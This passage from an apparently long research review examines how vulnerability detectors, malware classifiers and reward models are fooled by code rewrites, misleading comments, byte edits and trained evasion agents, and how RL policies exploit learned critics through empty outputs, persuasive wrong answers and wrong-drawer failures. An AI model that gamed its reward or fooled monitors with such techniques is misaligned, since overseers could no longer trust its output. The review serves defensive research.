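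All of these detectors are small or old by present standards. The best evidence on current agents comes from Tian and colleagues' tests of AntiAgent, a defensive tool for developers. JavaScript programs often ship as source code, so attackers can use agents to look for flaws that the developer has not yet found. AntiAgent rewrites a program before release to make this harder. The tests are relevant to learned critics because they measure how often a strong detector misses flaws after a rewrite.

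AntiAgent searched for effective rewrites on a separate set of 40 programs, using Claude Code with GLM-5.3 as the detector. It turned the successful rewrites into general rules, then applied them to the 40 test applications without knowing where their flaws were. The rewritten applications still passed all 10,062 of their own tests, and all 40 vulnerabilities could still be triggered.

| Agent | Recall on original programs | Recall on rewritten programs |
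|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 100% | 45% |
| OpenAnt with GPT-6.1-sol | 87.5% | 35% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1-sol | 62.5% | 30% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3 | 70% | 27.5% |

The agents also raised more false alarms. The share of Claude Code's reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from 78% to 49%.

When Tian and colleagues had a language model rewrite the programs without the rules, Codex's recall stayed at 62.5%. A standard obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read, lowered it to 50% but also broke some of the applications. AntiAgent lowered it to 30%. Some rewrites therefore hide flaws without any search, but the search found rewrites that hid more. The gap was smaller for Claude Code, whose recall fell to 52.5% with the obfuscator and 45% with AntiAgent. The rules worked about equally well against all four agents, although the search had used none of these combinations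 of agent and model, and they also worked on types of vulnerability absent from the search. A weakness that a policy learns to exploit in one critic may therefore exist in others.

### Misleading comments

All of these attacks changed the code itself. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) instead added only comments, which are notes for human readers that the compiler ignores. They tested whether false comments could make a detector accept a flaw it had already found.

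The experiment used 184 coding tasks built from real repairs of null-pointer flaws. A null pointer is an address that points to nothing, and a program that tries to use one usually crashes. For each task, an attacking model, Qwen3.6-27B, had to write a function containing such a flaw. The function had to compile and pass any tests the project had, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, had to confirm that the flaw was real. After these checks and a few exclusions, 125 flawed functions remained.

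All four detectors reason in words, but in different ways. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained to analyse vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG looks up similar past vulnerabilities and compares the function with them. VulTrial runs a debate in which one agent reports vulnerabilities, another defends the code, and a review board decides.

The attacking model read the detector's explanation of why the function was vulnerable and wrote ten different comments in response. If none changed the verdict, it revised them for up to five rounds, reading the detector's new explanations each time.

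| Detector | Built on | Flaws caught before the attack | Evasion rate, first comments | Evasion rate, after up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 115 of 125 | 81.7% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 113 of 125 | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 111 of 125 | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 105 of 125 | 100% | 100% |

Each detector ended up missing between 115 and 125 of the 125 flaws, including those it had missed before the attack. The attack also worked on use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Evasion rates for these flaws ranged from 73.1% against Vul-RAG to 100% against VulnLLM-R and VulTrial.

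The detectors did not accept every claim made in a comment. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru placed the same simple claim of safety next to each flaw, it changed only 2.6–17.3% of the verdicts, and the detectors often dismissed it as unverifiable. Much of the full attack's advantage over this fixed comment comes from feedback, because the detector's explanation reveals which assumption its verdict depends on. The number of attempts also matters, since the fixed comment got one try while the full attack got ten in the first round and up to sixty overall. On its first try, each type of tailored comment changed only 15–37% of the verdicts, averaged over the four detectors.

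Later rounds helped most against Vul-RAG, where they more than doubled the evasion rate. With the most useful comment types, about ten queries were enough to get more than half of the flaws past every detector, and thirty were enough for roughly 90%.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru trace the failures to a shared weakness they call the "comment trust prior". A detector sees only part of a program, and whether an operation is safe often depends on code elsewhere. When a comment made a plausible claim about something outside the visible code, the detectors tended to accept it, even though they could not check it and their own analysis had found a flaw.

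VulTrial's debate made this worse. In 70% of the successful attacks on it, the agent that looks for vulnerabilities accepted the claim outright. In the other 30%, that agent kept its objection, but the agent defending the code used the comment as an argument and the review board sided with the defence.

In this experiment, a model had instructions to plant a flaw and hide it. An ordinary policy has no such instructions, but ordinary development can give it similar feedback. An agent that revises a patch over many rounds of review also reads the critic's reasons and responds to them. If adding a reassuring comment ends the objections sooner than fixing the code, a process that rewards acceptance will favour the comment.

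### Defences against misleading comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried four defences. The simplest told the detector to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the code. A stronger version told the detector to reach a verdict from the code first and revise that verdict only if it found a real mistake in its own reasoning. The third made the first analysis in a separate call, using a copy of the code without comments, and gave the result to the detector along with the original. The attacker could adapt to each of these three over five rounds.

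| Detector | No defence | Instruction | Stronger instruction | Separate code-only analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.2% |

The instructions barely helped three of the detectors, which often described a comment as untrusted and then relied on it anyway. The same instructions cut the evasion rate against Vul-RAG by about half.

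The separate analysis stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R and about halved the evasion rate for OpenVul. It hardly protected VulTrial, because VulTrial's later agents are supposed to challenge earlier conclusions, so the misleading comment could still overturn the verdict. For Vul-RAG, the separate analysis was no better than a plain instruction, because Vul-RAG then ran a new search for similar vulnerabilities, and the results could override the analysis.

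The fourth defence used another language model to remove any comment whose claims it could not verify from the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the attacking comments got past this filter. The result looks much stronger than the others, but the test was easier because Wu and Nita-Rotaru reused comments from the earlier attacks and did not let the attacker adapt to the filter. Since the filter is a learned model, a policy trained to pass it could also learn which comments it lets through.

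Removing every comment would completely prevent attacks that use comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected the idea because earlier research had found that comments help detectors find real flaws. But for a critic that serves only as a training reward, losing some recall might be acceptable to remove an easy way of earning undeserved reward.

### What the detectors have learned

These results may mean that detectors have learned only superficial patterns, though the evidence for the small models is more mixed. When Li and colleagues replaced every variable name and text string with a neutral placeholder, the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on vulnerable and safe functions, fell by only 1%. The models must therefore have been using more than names, but they flagged fewer functions after the change, so they missed more flaws and raised fewer false alarms.

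A better explanation is that these models learned features that correlate with vulnerabilities in code as people usually write it. Such features can be useful on ordinary code and still fail once someone selects for code that lacks them. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why over-optimised reward models fail.

The detectors in *ALIBI* failed differently, because they had found the flaws before the comments were added. VulnLLM-R, the clearest case, let through 91.2% of the flaws it had caught, but none when it kept a separate analysis of the code without comments. It could read the code well enough to find these flaws, but it gave too much weight to unverified claims. More training on labelled vulnerabilities might not correct this if the examples never include a convincing false claim.

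The coding agents seem to have difficulty following a long chain of evidence. Tian and colleagues examined twelve flaws that Codex still found after the rewrite. In all twelve, the path from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation had stayed short and traceable. The agents can test their suspicions by running code, but a wrong idea of how data moves through the program can lead them to test the wrong thing.

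The age and size of the detectors limit how far the highest figures apply today. The models that Yang and colleagues attacked have between 125 and 220 million parameters and date from 2020 and 2021. Two of the four detectors in *ALIBI* use models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the other two use GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Evasion rates above 90% may overstate how easily a comment would mislead a current agent that can open the rest of the repository and check the claim. But even Opus 5.5 found fewer flaws in the rewritten programs, 18 instead of 40.

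## Attacks on malware classifiers

Malware classifiers look for programs that are harmful by design, whereas vulnerability detectors look for mistakes in code that usually has a legitimate purpose. Antivirus products use malware classifiers to screen files before anyone opens them. An early experiment on evading these classifiers trained an agent by reinforcement learning on a critic's verdicts.

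### From a program to a verdict

Many classifiers are *static*, meaning they examine a file without running it. An ordinary program, the feature extractor, first turns the file into a list of numbers. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) described each Windows program with 2,350 numbers, including counts of readable text and the frequency of each byte value. For Android apps, a widely used extractor called DREBIN lists features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The classifier then typically records a 1 or a 0 for each of 10,000 features chosen during training.

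A learned model turns these numbers into a score, and the classifier flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. In the simplest models, each feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present. Suppose an app has two suspicious features with weights of 2 and 1.5, and the threshold is 3. The score is 3.5, so the classifier flags the app. If the attacker adds a feature that is common in legitimate apps and has a weight of −1, the score falls to 2.5 and the app passes, although it still does the same harm.

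Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that spammers could get past filters by adding "good words" to a message. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that the first layer of a typical neural malware classifier also adds up contributions from all the features present, so harmless additions can cancel out signs of malice.

Most files on a customer's computer are harmless, so vendors tend to set the threshold cautiously to limit false alarms. Anderson and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a recall of about 90% and a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that threshold, the classifier missed about a tenth of malware before anyone tried to disguise it.

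### Changing the numbers and changing the program

The easiest attack to study directly changes the list of numbers that represents a file. A researcher looks for a change *δ* to a malicious file's features *x* that makes the classifier accept *x* + *δ*. This is realistic for images, because the features are the pixels and a changed list of pixels is still an image. But a feature extractor discards most of a program, so nobody can simply convert an altered list back into a program, and there may be no working program that matches it. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on an Android classifier that reached evasion rates of 50–84% without producing a malicious file.

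In a *problem-space attack*, the attacker has to edit the program itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on such an attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically, the edited program must still do what the original did, it should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edits must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Edits also have side effects, because code that adds one useful feature often adds others, and some of those may make the program look more suspicious.

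Checking that an edited program still works is hard, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Researchers therefore run tests, and weak tests inflate the reported evasion rates. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks on Android classifiers often produced apps that failed to build or no longer worked properly, so the earlier evasion rates were too high. Many of the earlier evaluations had checked little more than whether an app would install and start, which can miss broken malicious code because that code often runs in the background. Scano and colleagues compared each app's logs and system calls before and after editing, and under this stricter test their own attack still reached high evasion rates against four classifiers with few queries.

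A fair test of an attack on a malware classifier uses programs that still work after they are edited. If an edit breaks a malicious program, the program is no longer a threat, so a classifier that accepts it has not missed anything. A policy in training also has to submit a complete patch or proof and cannot set the critic's internal numbers directly, so an attack that works only on those numbers is weak evidence of what a policy could do.

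The size of an edit matters much less for malware than for images. An altered image has to look almost unchanged to a person, so many defences guarantee correct verdicts only for small changes. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that malware's victims never look at its bytes. So an attacker can make a program many times longer as long as it still works.

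### An agent trained on verdicts

Most earlier attacks on malware classifiers used the classifier's internal parameters or its numerical score. Anderson and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to evade a classifier from its verdicts alone. In each round, the agent received a malicious Windows file and could make up to ten edits from a fixed set meant to preserve the program's function. It earned a reward of 10 if the classifier labeled the edited file benign and nothing otherwise.

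Anderson and colleagues trained four agents, each on a different collection of malware and limited to 50,000 edits in total. They tested each agent on 200 files that neither it nor the classifier had seen, and compared its results with those of random edits.

| Malware collection | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random edits |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare (mixed) | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
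| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The largest difference, three percentage points, amounts to at most six files and could easily be due to chance. So the experiment mainly showed that random edits could fool this classifier, although work on learned evasion often starts from it. Training the agent added little, even though the agent had the unusual advantage of seeing each file described by the same features the classifier used.

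The evasion rates may also be too high. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evading files, only eight worked, although every edit was supposed to keep the files working. They attributed the failures to unusual uses of the file format that their editing software did not handle correctly.

After the classifier was retrained with 1,543 evading ransomware files added to its training data, the agent's evasion rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. But the editing software had left recognisable traces in the files, so the classifier may have learned to spot the software instead of the malware. The agent also received no further training against the new classifier, so it had no chance to find new weaknesses.

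Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* describes a small language model that a researcher trained in 2025 on Defender's responses. The model evaded Defender in about 8% of attempts, compared with about 1% for two general-purpose models.

### The attack on Gmail's file router

Gmail runs a fast scan of attachments for signs of known malware, uses other components to identify each file's type, and then examines the file more closely with a scanner specialised in that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Magika does not judge whether a file is malicious, but if it mistakes a PDF for something else, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that was not built for PDFs.

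Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the same version that Gmail used, so Nasr and colleagues could calculate which bytes most influenced its output. When they ignored whether the edited files would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They then repeated the attack on seven common formats, allowing only changes that kept each file valid, and needed 13 bytes to reach the same rate.

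The 90% evasion rate is for Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated an attack on the whole pipeline once, with Google's permission, and Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to an account they controlled. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they had to get around some of Gmail's other rules in ways that might make a recipient less likely to open the file. The only malicious files they confirmed still worked were those used in the demonstration.

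Replacing the published model with a retrained one gives little protection against an attacker who can train enough substitute models. Nasr and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but from a different random start. With ten changed bytes, attacks designed on the first model fooled the second only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. But when attackers looked for changes that fooled many substitutes at once, the attack became almost as effective as one designed on the target. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads failed as a defence in the same way.

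Adversarial training helped only against attacks no larger than those used in training, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed up to 15.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. A change to one byte then affects other bytes in a way that depends on the key, so a change that fools a substitute model with a different key rarely fools the real one. An attacker with 512 substitute models reached an evasion rate of only 20% after changing 50 bytes. More rounds made the model much less accurate.

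The fall from 90% to 20% overstates what the scrambling achieved, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second had only substitutes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can attack the protected model directly, or send it many queries, can still evade it. A policy in training is in a similar position, since the critic scores every output it produces. A secret key would therefore do little to protect a critic used as a reward, though it could help protect a separate critic that the policy never trains on.

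### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

Another defence is to build a classifier whose malware score can never fall when someone adds content to a file. Such a classifier is *monotone*. If *S* is the set of features in a program and *o* is any set of added features, the score *f* satisfies

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

The classifier that Herzog and colleagues built, MalSets, has this property because of how it combines features. A neural network gives each feature a value on 200 separate scales, or channels. For each channel *j*, MalSets keeps only the highest value found anywhere in the program, *r*ⱼ, and calculates

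*f*(*S*) = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₂₀₀*r*₂₀₀ + *b*

where *b* is a constant and no weight *w*ⱼ is negative. A new feature can raise the highest value in a channel or leave it unchanged, but it cannot lower it. Since no weight is negative, the total cannot fall either. In the earlier example, the added feature with a weight of −1 hid the app by cancelling part of the evidence. MalSets rules out this kind of cancellation.

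The guarantee holds no matter how much the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. In tests on Android apps, none of five attacks evaded MalSets. When Herzog and colleagues removed the restriction on the weights, the strongest attack evaded the classifier 96.5% of the time.

The guarantee does not cover edits that remove or disguise features already in the program. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotone classifiers with others trained to resist both insertions and deletions. The monotone classifiers resisted insertions better, but the others held up better when attackers could make any kind of change.

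Gimenez and colleagues proved that every classifier robust to a given set of edits can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. For example, a feature that counts two equivalent system functions together stays the same when an attacker replaces one with the other. Their system learns such transformations from examples of attacks, so its protection against a new kind of edit depends on whether the examples covered it.

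The price is accuracy, because a monotone classifier cannot treat anything in a file as evidence that the file is safe. If a malicious app differs from a legitimate one only in what it lacks, the classifier cannot flag the first without also flagging the second. Herzog and colleagues measured the cost with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged apps that are really malicious. Without an attack, MalSets scored 38.4 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for the version without the restriction. Under the strongest attack, MalSets stayed at 38.4 and the other version fell to 2.3. Three older designs lost between 23% and 65% of their F1 score when made monotone, compared with 20% for MalSets. (All the scores are low partly because the classifiers started with data from 2021 and had to judge apps released up to three years later, with only a few hundred new labels a month.)

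Monotone scoring suits malware because adding harmless code to a malicious program never makes it safe. But programmers often fix a flaw by adding code, such as a check on the length of an input. A critic whose risk estimate could never fall after an addition would rate the repaired program at least as risky as before. For a critic of code, monotone scoring makes more sense when applied to comments and explanations, which can influence a verdict but cannot fix the program.

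### When evasion is easy or hard

Comparing Herzog and colleagues' five attacks shows how much feedback and knowledge help an attacker. Each attack could add as many as 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps to a malicious app. The table gives the average evasion rate across the non-monotone classifiers.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random additions | Verdicts | 62.3% |
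| Informed random additions | Verdicts and features | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | Verdicts, features and scores | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | Verdicts, features and scores | 89.5% |
| Adversarial Program Generation | Everything, including the model | 96.4% |

More knowledge usually helped, but AdvDroidZero did no better than blind additions even though it had the scores, so the search method matters too. The rates are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction, because Herzog and colleagues used precomputed effects on the features instead of building and running every edited app.

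Blind additions did so well partly because the attacker could keep trying. If each version of a file had an independent 1% chance of passing, an attacker with 100 versions would succeed about 63% of the time, and one with 500 versions more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but 1% is a plausible figure for a single try, since between 1.2% and 4.9% of the edits Anderson and colleagues' agents made during training produced a file that passed. More recent work, such as *REPLICANT* (2026), also trains attackers on verdicts alone, and uses those attackers to make classifiers harder to evade.

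An attacker can choose only among variants of a program that keep its malicious function, and for some programs the classifier may catch every such variant. *Phantomware* (2026) makes the point formally that more tries cannot help in those cases. A policy trained against a critic does not face this limit, because it can write a completely different patch or fix the flaw.

Evasion is harder when the attacker has to practise on a substitute classifier, as the first results with a retrained Magika showed, but different classifiers often share weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues submitted their edited files to VirusTotal, which checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. For the mixed collection, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the agent's edits, and to 16 after random edits. The random edits were not aimed at any classifier, so the drop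 probably reflects a general sensitivity to unfamiliar files more than a specific flaw that the engines shared. Scano and colleagues' attack, which used stricter tests of whether apps still worked, also cut detections on VirusTotal by about half.

In the Gmail study, changes that fooled many substitute models at once were the most likely to fool a model the attacker had never used. A policy trained against several similar critics may likewise learn to make errors that are also missed by a critic the developers kept in reserve to check its final work.

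## What happens when a policy is trained on a learned score

Like an attacker, a policy in training receives feedback from a critic and changes its output until the critic accepts it. The two have different goals and can change different things.

| | Attacker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get a particular flawed or malicious program accepted | Get the highest average score over many tasks |
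| Feedback | Verdicts, often scores, sometimes the whole model | A score or verdict on every output |
| Number of tries | Often fewer than a hundred per program | Thousands per training run |
| Freedom to change the output | Must keep the flaw | Can fix the flaw, write something else or write nothing |
| Limit on the change | The program must still work | A KL penalty, if the developer uses one |

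Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker had at most sixty tries at each function, while each main training run in a robot experiment by Luo and colleagues included 5,040 scored attempts. A policy also keeps what it learns, so a habit that earned reward on one task can spread to others. But many tries do not guarantee success. The agent that Anderson and colleagues trained on a malware classifier's verdicts did barely better than random edits.

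An attacker modifying malware has to keep the malicious code, but a policy in training is free to change what its output does. This can make training safer than an attack, because the policy can fix the flaw, or riskier, because it can abandon the task. Even an empty program gets full reward if the critic accepts it. The KL penalty, which has no counterpart in an attack, discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

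If training works like an attack, a critic's accuracy on ordinary outputs should be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward, because detectors missed many more flaws once someone searched for versions that would pass. Policies should exploit a critic most when they rarely produce correct work, because fooling the critic is then the easier way to get a high score. Some of their errors should also get past critics not used in training, because edits that fooled one detector often fooled others.

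*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of critics for robots, similarly predicts that training drives a policy towards outputs that the critic scores wrongly, because those outputs get the highest scores. The survey adds that one statistical method for detecting failures works for a fixed policy but works less well for one trained against the detector.

Researchers have tested these predictions on policies that nobody told to deceive. (Others have rewarded policies for hiding flaws, as a way of retraining the critic.)

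### Policies that can hardly solve the task

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The critics were *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. One, from the Skywork family, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the policy's reward was the estimate after the last step. The other, from the Qwen family, is meant to detect the first wrong step, and the reward was the score of the weakest step. Tiwari and colleagues checked the final answers separately and did not use the results in the reward.

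The paper summarises the outcome as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With the Skywork critic, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen critic, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

To find out what the first policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had it solve problems from the 2025 competition, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but nearly every answer on the training problems was still wrong, so much of the new content probably raised the critic's score without making the solutions more correct.

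Before training, style had seemed to have almost no effect on the critics' scores. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, a larger Skywork critic's average score changed by only 0.02. UniXcoder, the vulnerability detector, had shown the same pattern: ordinary rewrites barely affected it, but a search for rewrites that would pass found many.

The Qwen critic shows how much it matters whether a policy can abandon the task. Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the critics directly, by searching for a string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The attack raised the average score from the small Skywork critic from 0.237 to 0.954. It failed against the Qwen critic, where the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, yet this was the critic that the policy exploited fastest in training. The attack had to leave the flawed solution in place,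 so the critic could still find a wrong step. In training, the policy wrote only a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem, which contained no mathematics and so no wrong step to find.

Both runs show growth, meaning that missed flaws became more common. The run with the Skywork critic also involved some concealment, because part of the gain came from wording that helped wrong solutions pass. The run with the Qwen critic involved none, since anyone reading the output would see that it contained no answer.

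Tiwari and colleagues ran their experiment under very unfavourable conditions. The policy was very small, the problems came from one competition, and it solved almost none of them before training, so there were hardly any correct solutions for training to make more common. They had no comparison policy trained on correct answers, so the experiment cannot show how much a better critic would have helped. Leading models now solve most problems of this kind, so they can raise their scores by writing correct solutions.

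Other policies have also stopped attempting the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment with a judge that only accepted or rejected answers. Five of ten training runs with this judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. A judge's weakness matters only if the policy happens to produce an output that triggers it, and chance seems to play a large part in that. Against another judge, 94% of outputs became a stock opening phrase.

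A critic's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which compared several verifiers as rewards for mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems, as a substitute for ground truth. A small verifier fine-tuned to check answers did well on the fixed test, but the policy learned to exploit it and training eventually collapsed. Neither a verifier without the fine-tuning nor a rule-based checker had this problem. Fine-tuning seems to have made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to fool.

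In conversation, too, a policy can find a feature that the critic overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The policy apologised persistently and earned inflated scores, and training collapsed. The paper attributes such failures to a reward model that learned from limited data and then stays fixed while the policy moves away from that data. It gives one example and no rates, so it is evidence that this can happen but not of how often. Training made this flaw more frequent but did not hide it, because a reader would notice the apologies at once.

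These critics all had unplanned flaws. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) took an exact checker and weakened it on purpose in several ways, such as checking only outcomes or handing the judgment to a language model. It then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each weakened version and scored every output with the exact checker. The policy exploited the versions that were too lenient. Training on one of them produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every repetition, although not every difference was statistically significant. A second lenient version, built differently, lowered it further. This supports OpenAI's decision to favour recall in its training-time checks.

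### Successes and missed flaws that rise together

Luo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice than a collapse. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes it opened the upper drawer instead, which they call a wrong-object failure. The critic, Robometer, estimated the probability of success from eight images of each attempt. A simulator provided the ground truth by recording which drawer had moved.

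Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed under different rewards.

| Reward | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned critic | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

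The comparison with the simulator makes the experiment convincing because the task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the extra wrong-object failures must come from the critic. Under Robometer, success rose from 17% to 27%, which would have satisfied a developer who watched only that figure. But wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25% of attempts, and from 17% to 34% of all failures.

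Robometer had also passed the usual test of accuracy. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. In most failures, though, the arm made little progress, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-object one, Robometer ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, so the overall figure was

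0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The high score on easy failures hid a near-total inability to tell hard failures from successes. Robometer's published training recipe includes a threshold for declaring success. In a related set of attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed it, compared with 73% of the real successes.

The reweighting formula explains why successes and wrong-object failures both became more common. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, well above the 0.32 average for all attempts. Training therefore increased the share of both and reduced the share of attempts that made no progress.

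Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. They predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong-object failures in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. These failures rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

To make such a prediction, a developer needs only the starting policy. They run it a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and compare the critic's average score for each kind of failure with its scores for the outcomes that failure could replace. The prediction was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and in seven of them it was made before training. The developer must know which kind of failure to look for, which is easier for tasks involving drawers than for software.

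A KL penalty would have helped little. When the policy was trained on Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures increased steadily with distance from the starting policy, so stopping earlier would have reduced them but not prevented them. Distance also could not reveal the problem, because policies trained on rewards that did not increase these failures moved about as far.

Changing what the critic saw worked better. Before Robometer scored an attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position in the simulation and rendered the images again. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9. Deleting comments before a critic reads code similarly removes something that can affect the score without making the program correct.

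The effect carried over from simulation to a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The evidence comes from two simple tasks and small policies built for them. It is the clearest measurement of a flaw growing during training, but the flaw was not concealed. The robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer before training too, and anyone watching could see the mistake.

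### Learned rewards for secure code

Wu and colleagues used a vulnerability detector as a reward. The detector missed about a fifth of vulnerable samples, but training on it still raised the share of secure programs on their benchmarks by 11–16%. A combined measure of security and whether the code works rose by about 10%. Earlier methods had lowered that measure by 14–54%, mostly because they made the code more secure but less likely to work.

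Two features of the design probably helped. Wu and colleagues wrote each task to invite a particular type of weakness and told the detector which type to look for, so it didn't have to search for every possible flaw. Their rewards for length and structure also made it harder for the policy to abandon the task. A program earned the full reward for length only if it was between 70% and 150% as long as the original policy's version.

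This result is strong evidence that an imperfect critic can still be useful as a reward. It does not rule out an increase in missed flaws, which can become more common even while total errors decline. To check for that, Wu and colleagues would have had to run the detector on the remaining flaws and count how many it missed.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters on several security rewards, including a learned model that scores code. All the policies raised their own rewards. But on hidden tests of security and function, the ones trained on the learned score did worse than those whose reward came from running the code. The rise in the learned score overstated the benefit, though this does not mean that training on it made the code worse than it was at the start.

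The same problem appeared without training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini revise programs over five rounds, using feedback from a language model that judged the source code. The share of programs the judge rated secure rose by 16.0 points, while the share that passed the hidden tests did not rise. Most likely, the judge was rating more flawed programs as secure. Some of the increase could also have come from sound programs that the judge had wrongly flagged at first, or from programs that became secure but stopped working.

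### Errors that people find harder to spot

The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence for concealment, but it has since drawn a serious objection. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For questions about long passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks that people tend to make.

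Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site judged the answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges were paid more when they were right.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
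| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges tried at least as hard after the model was trained, and on programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. But while wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a judge wrote, those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

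In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report two problems they found in the code for the question-answering experiment. First, the training software cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward models did not see the passages at all. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the critic could not recognise it, so the main thing left to reward was a persuasive argument.

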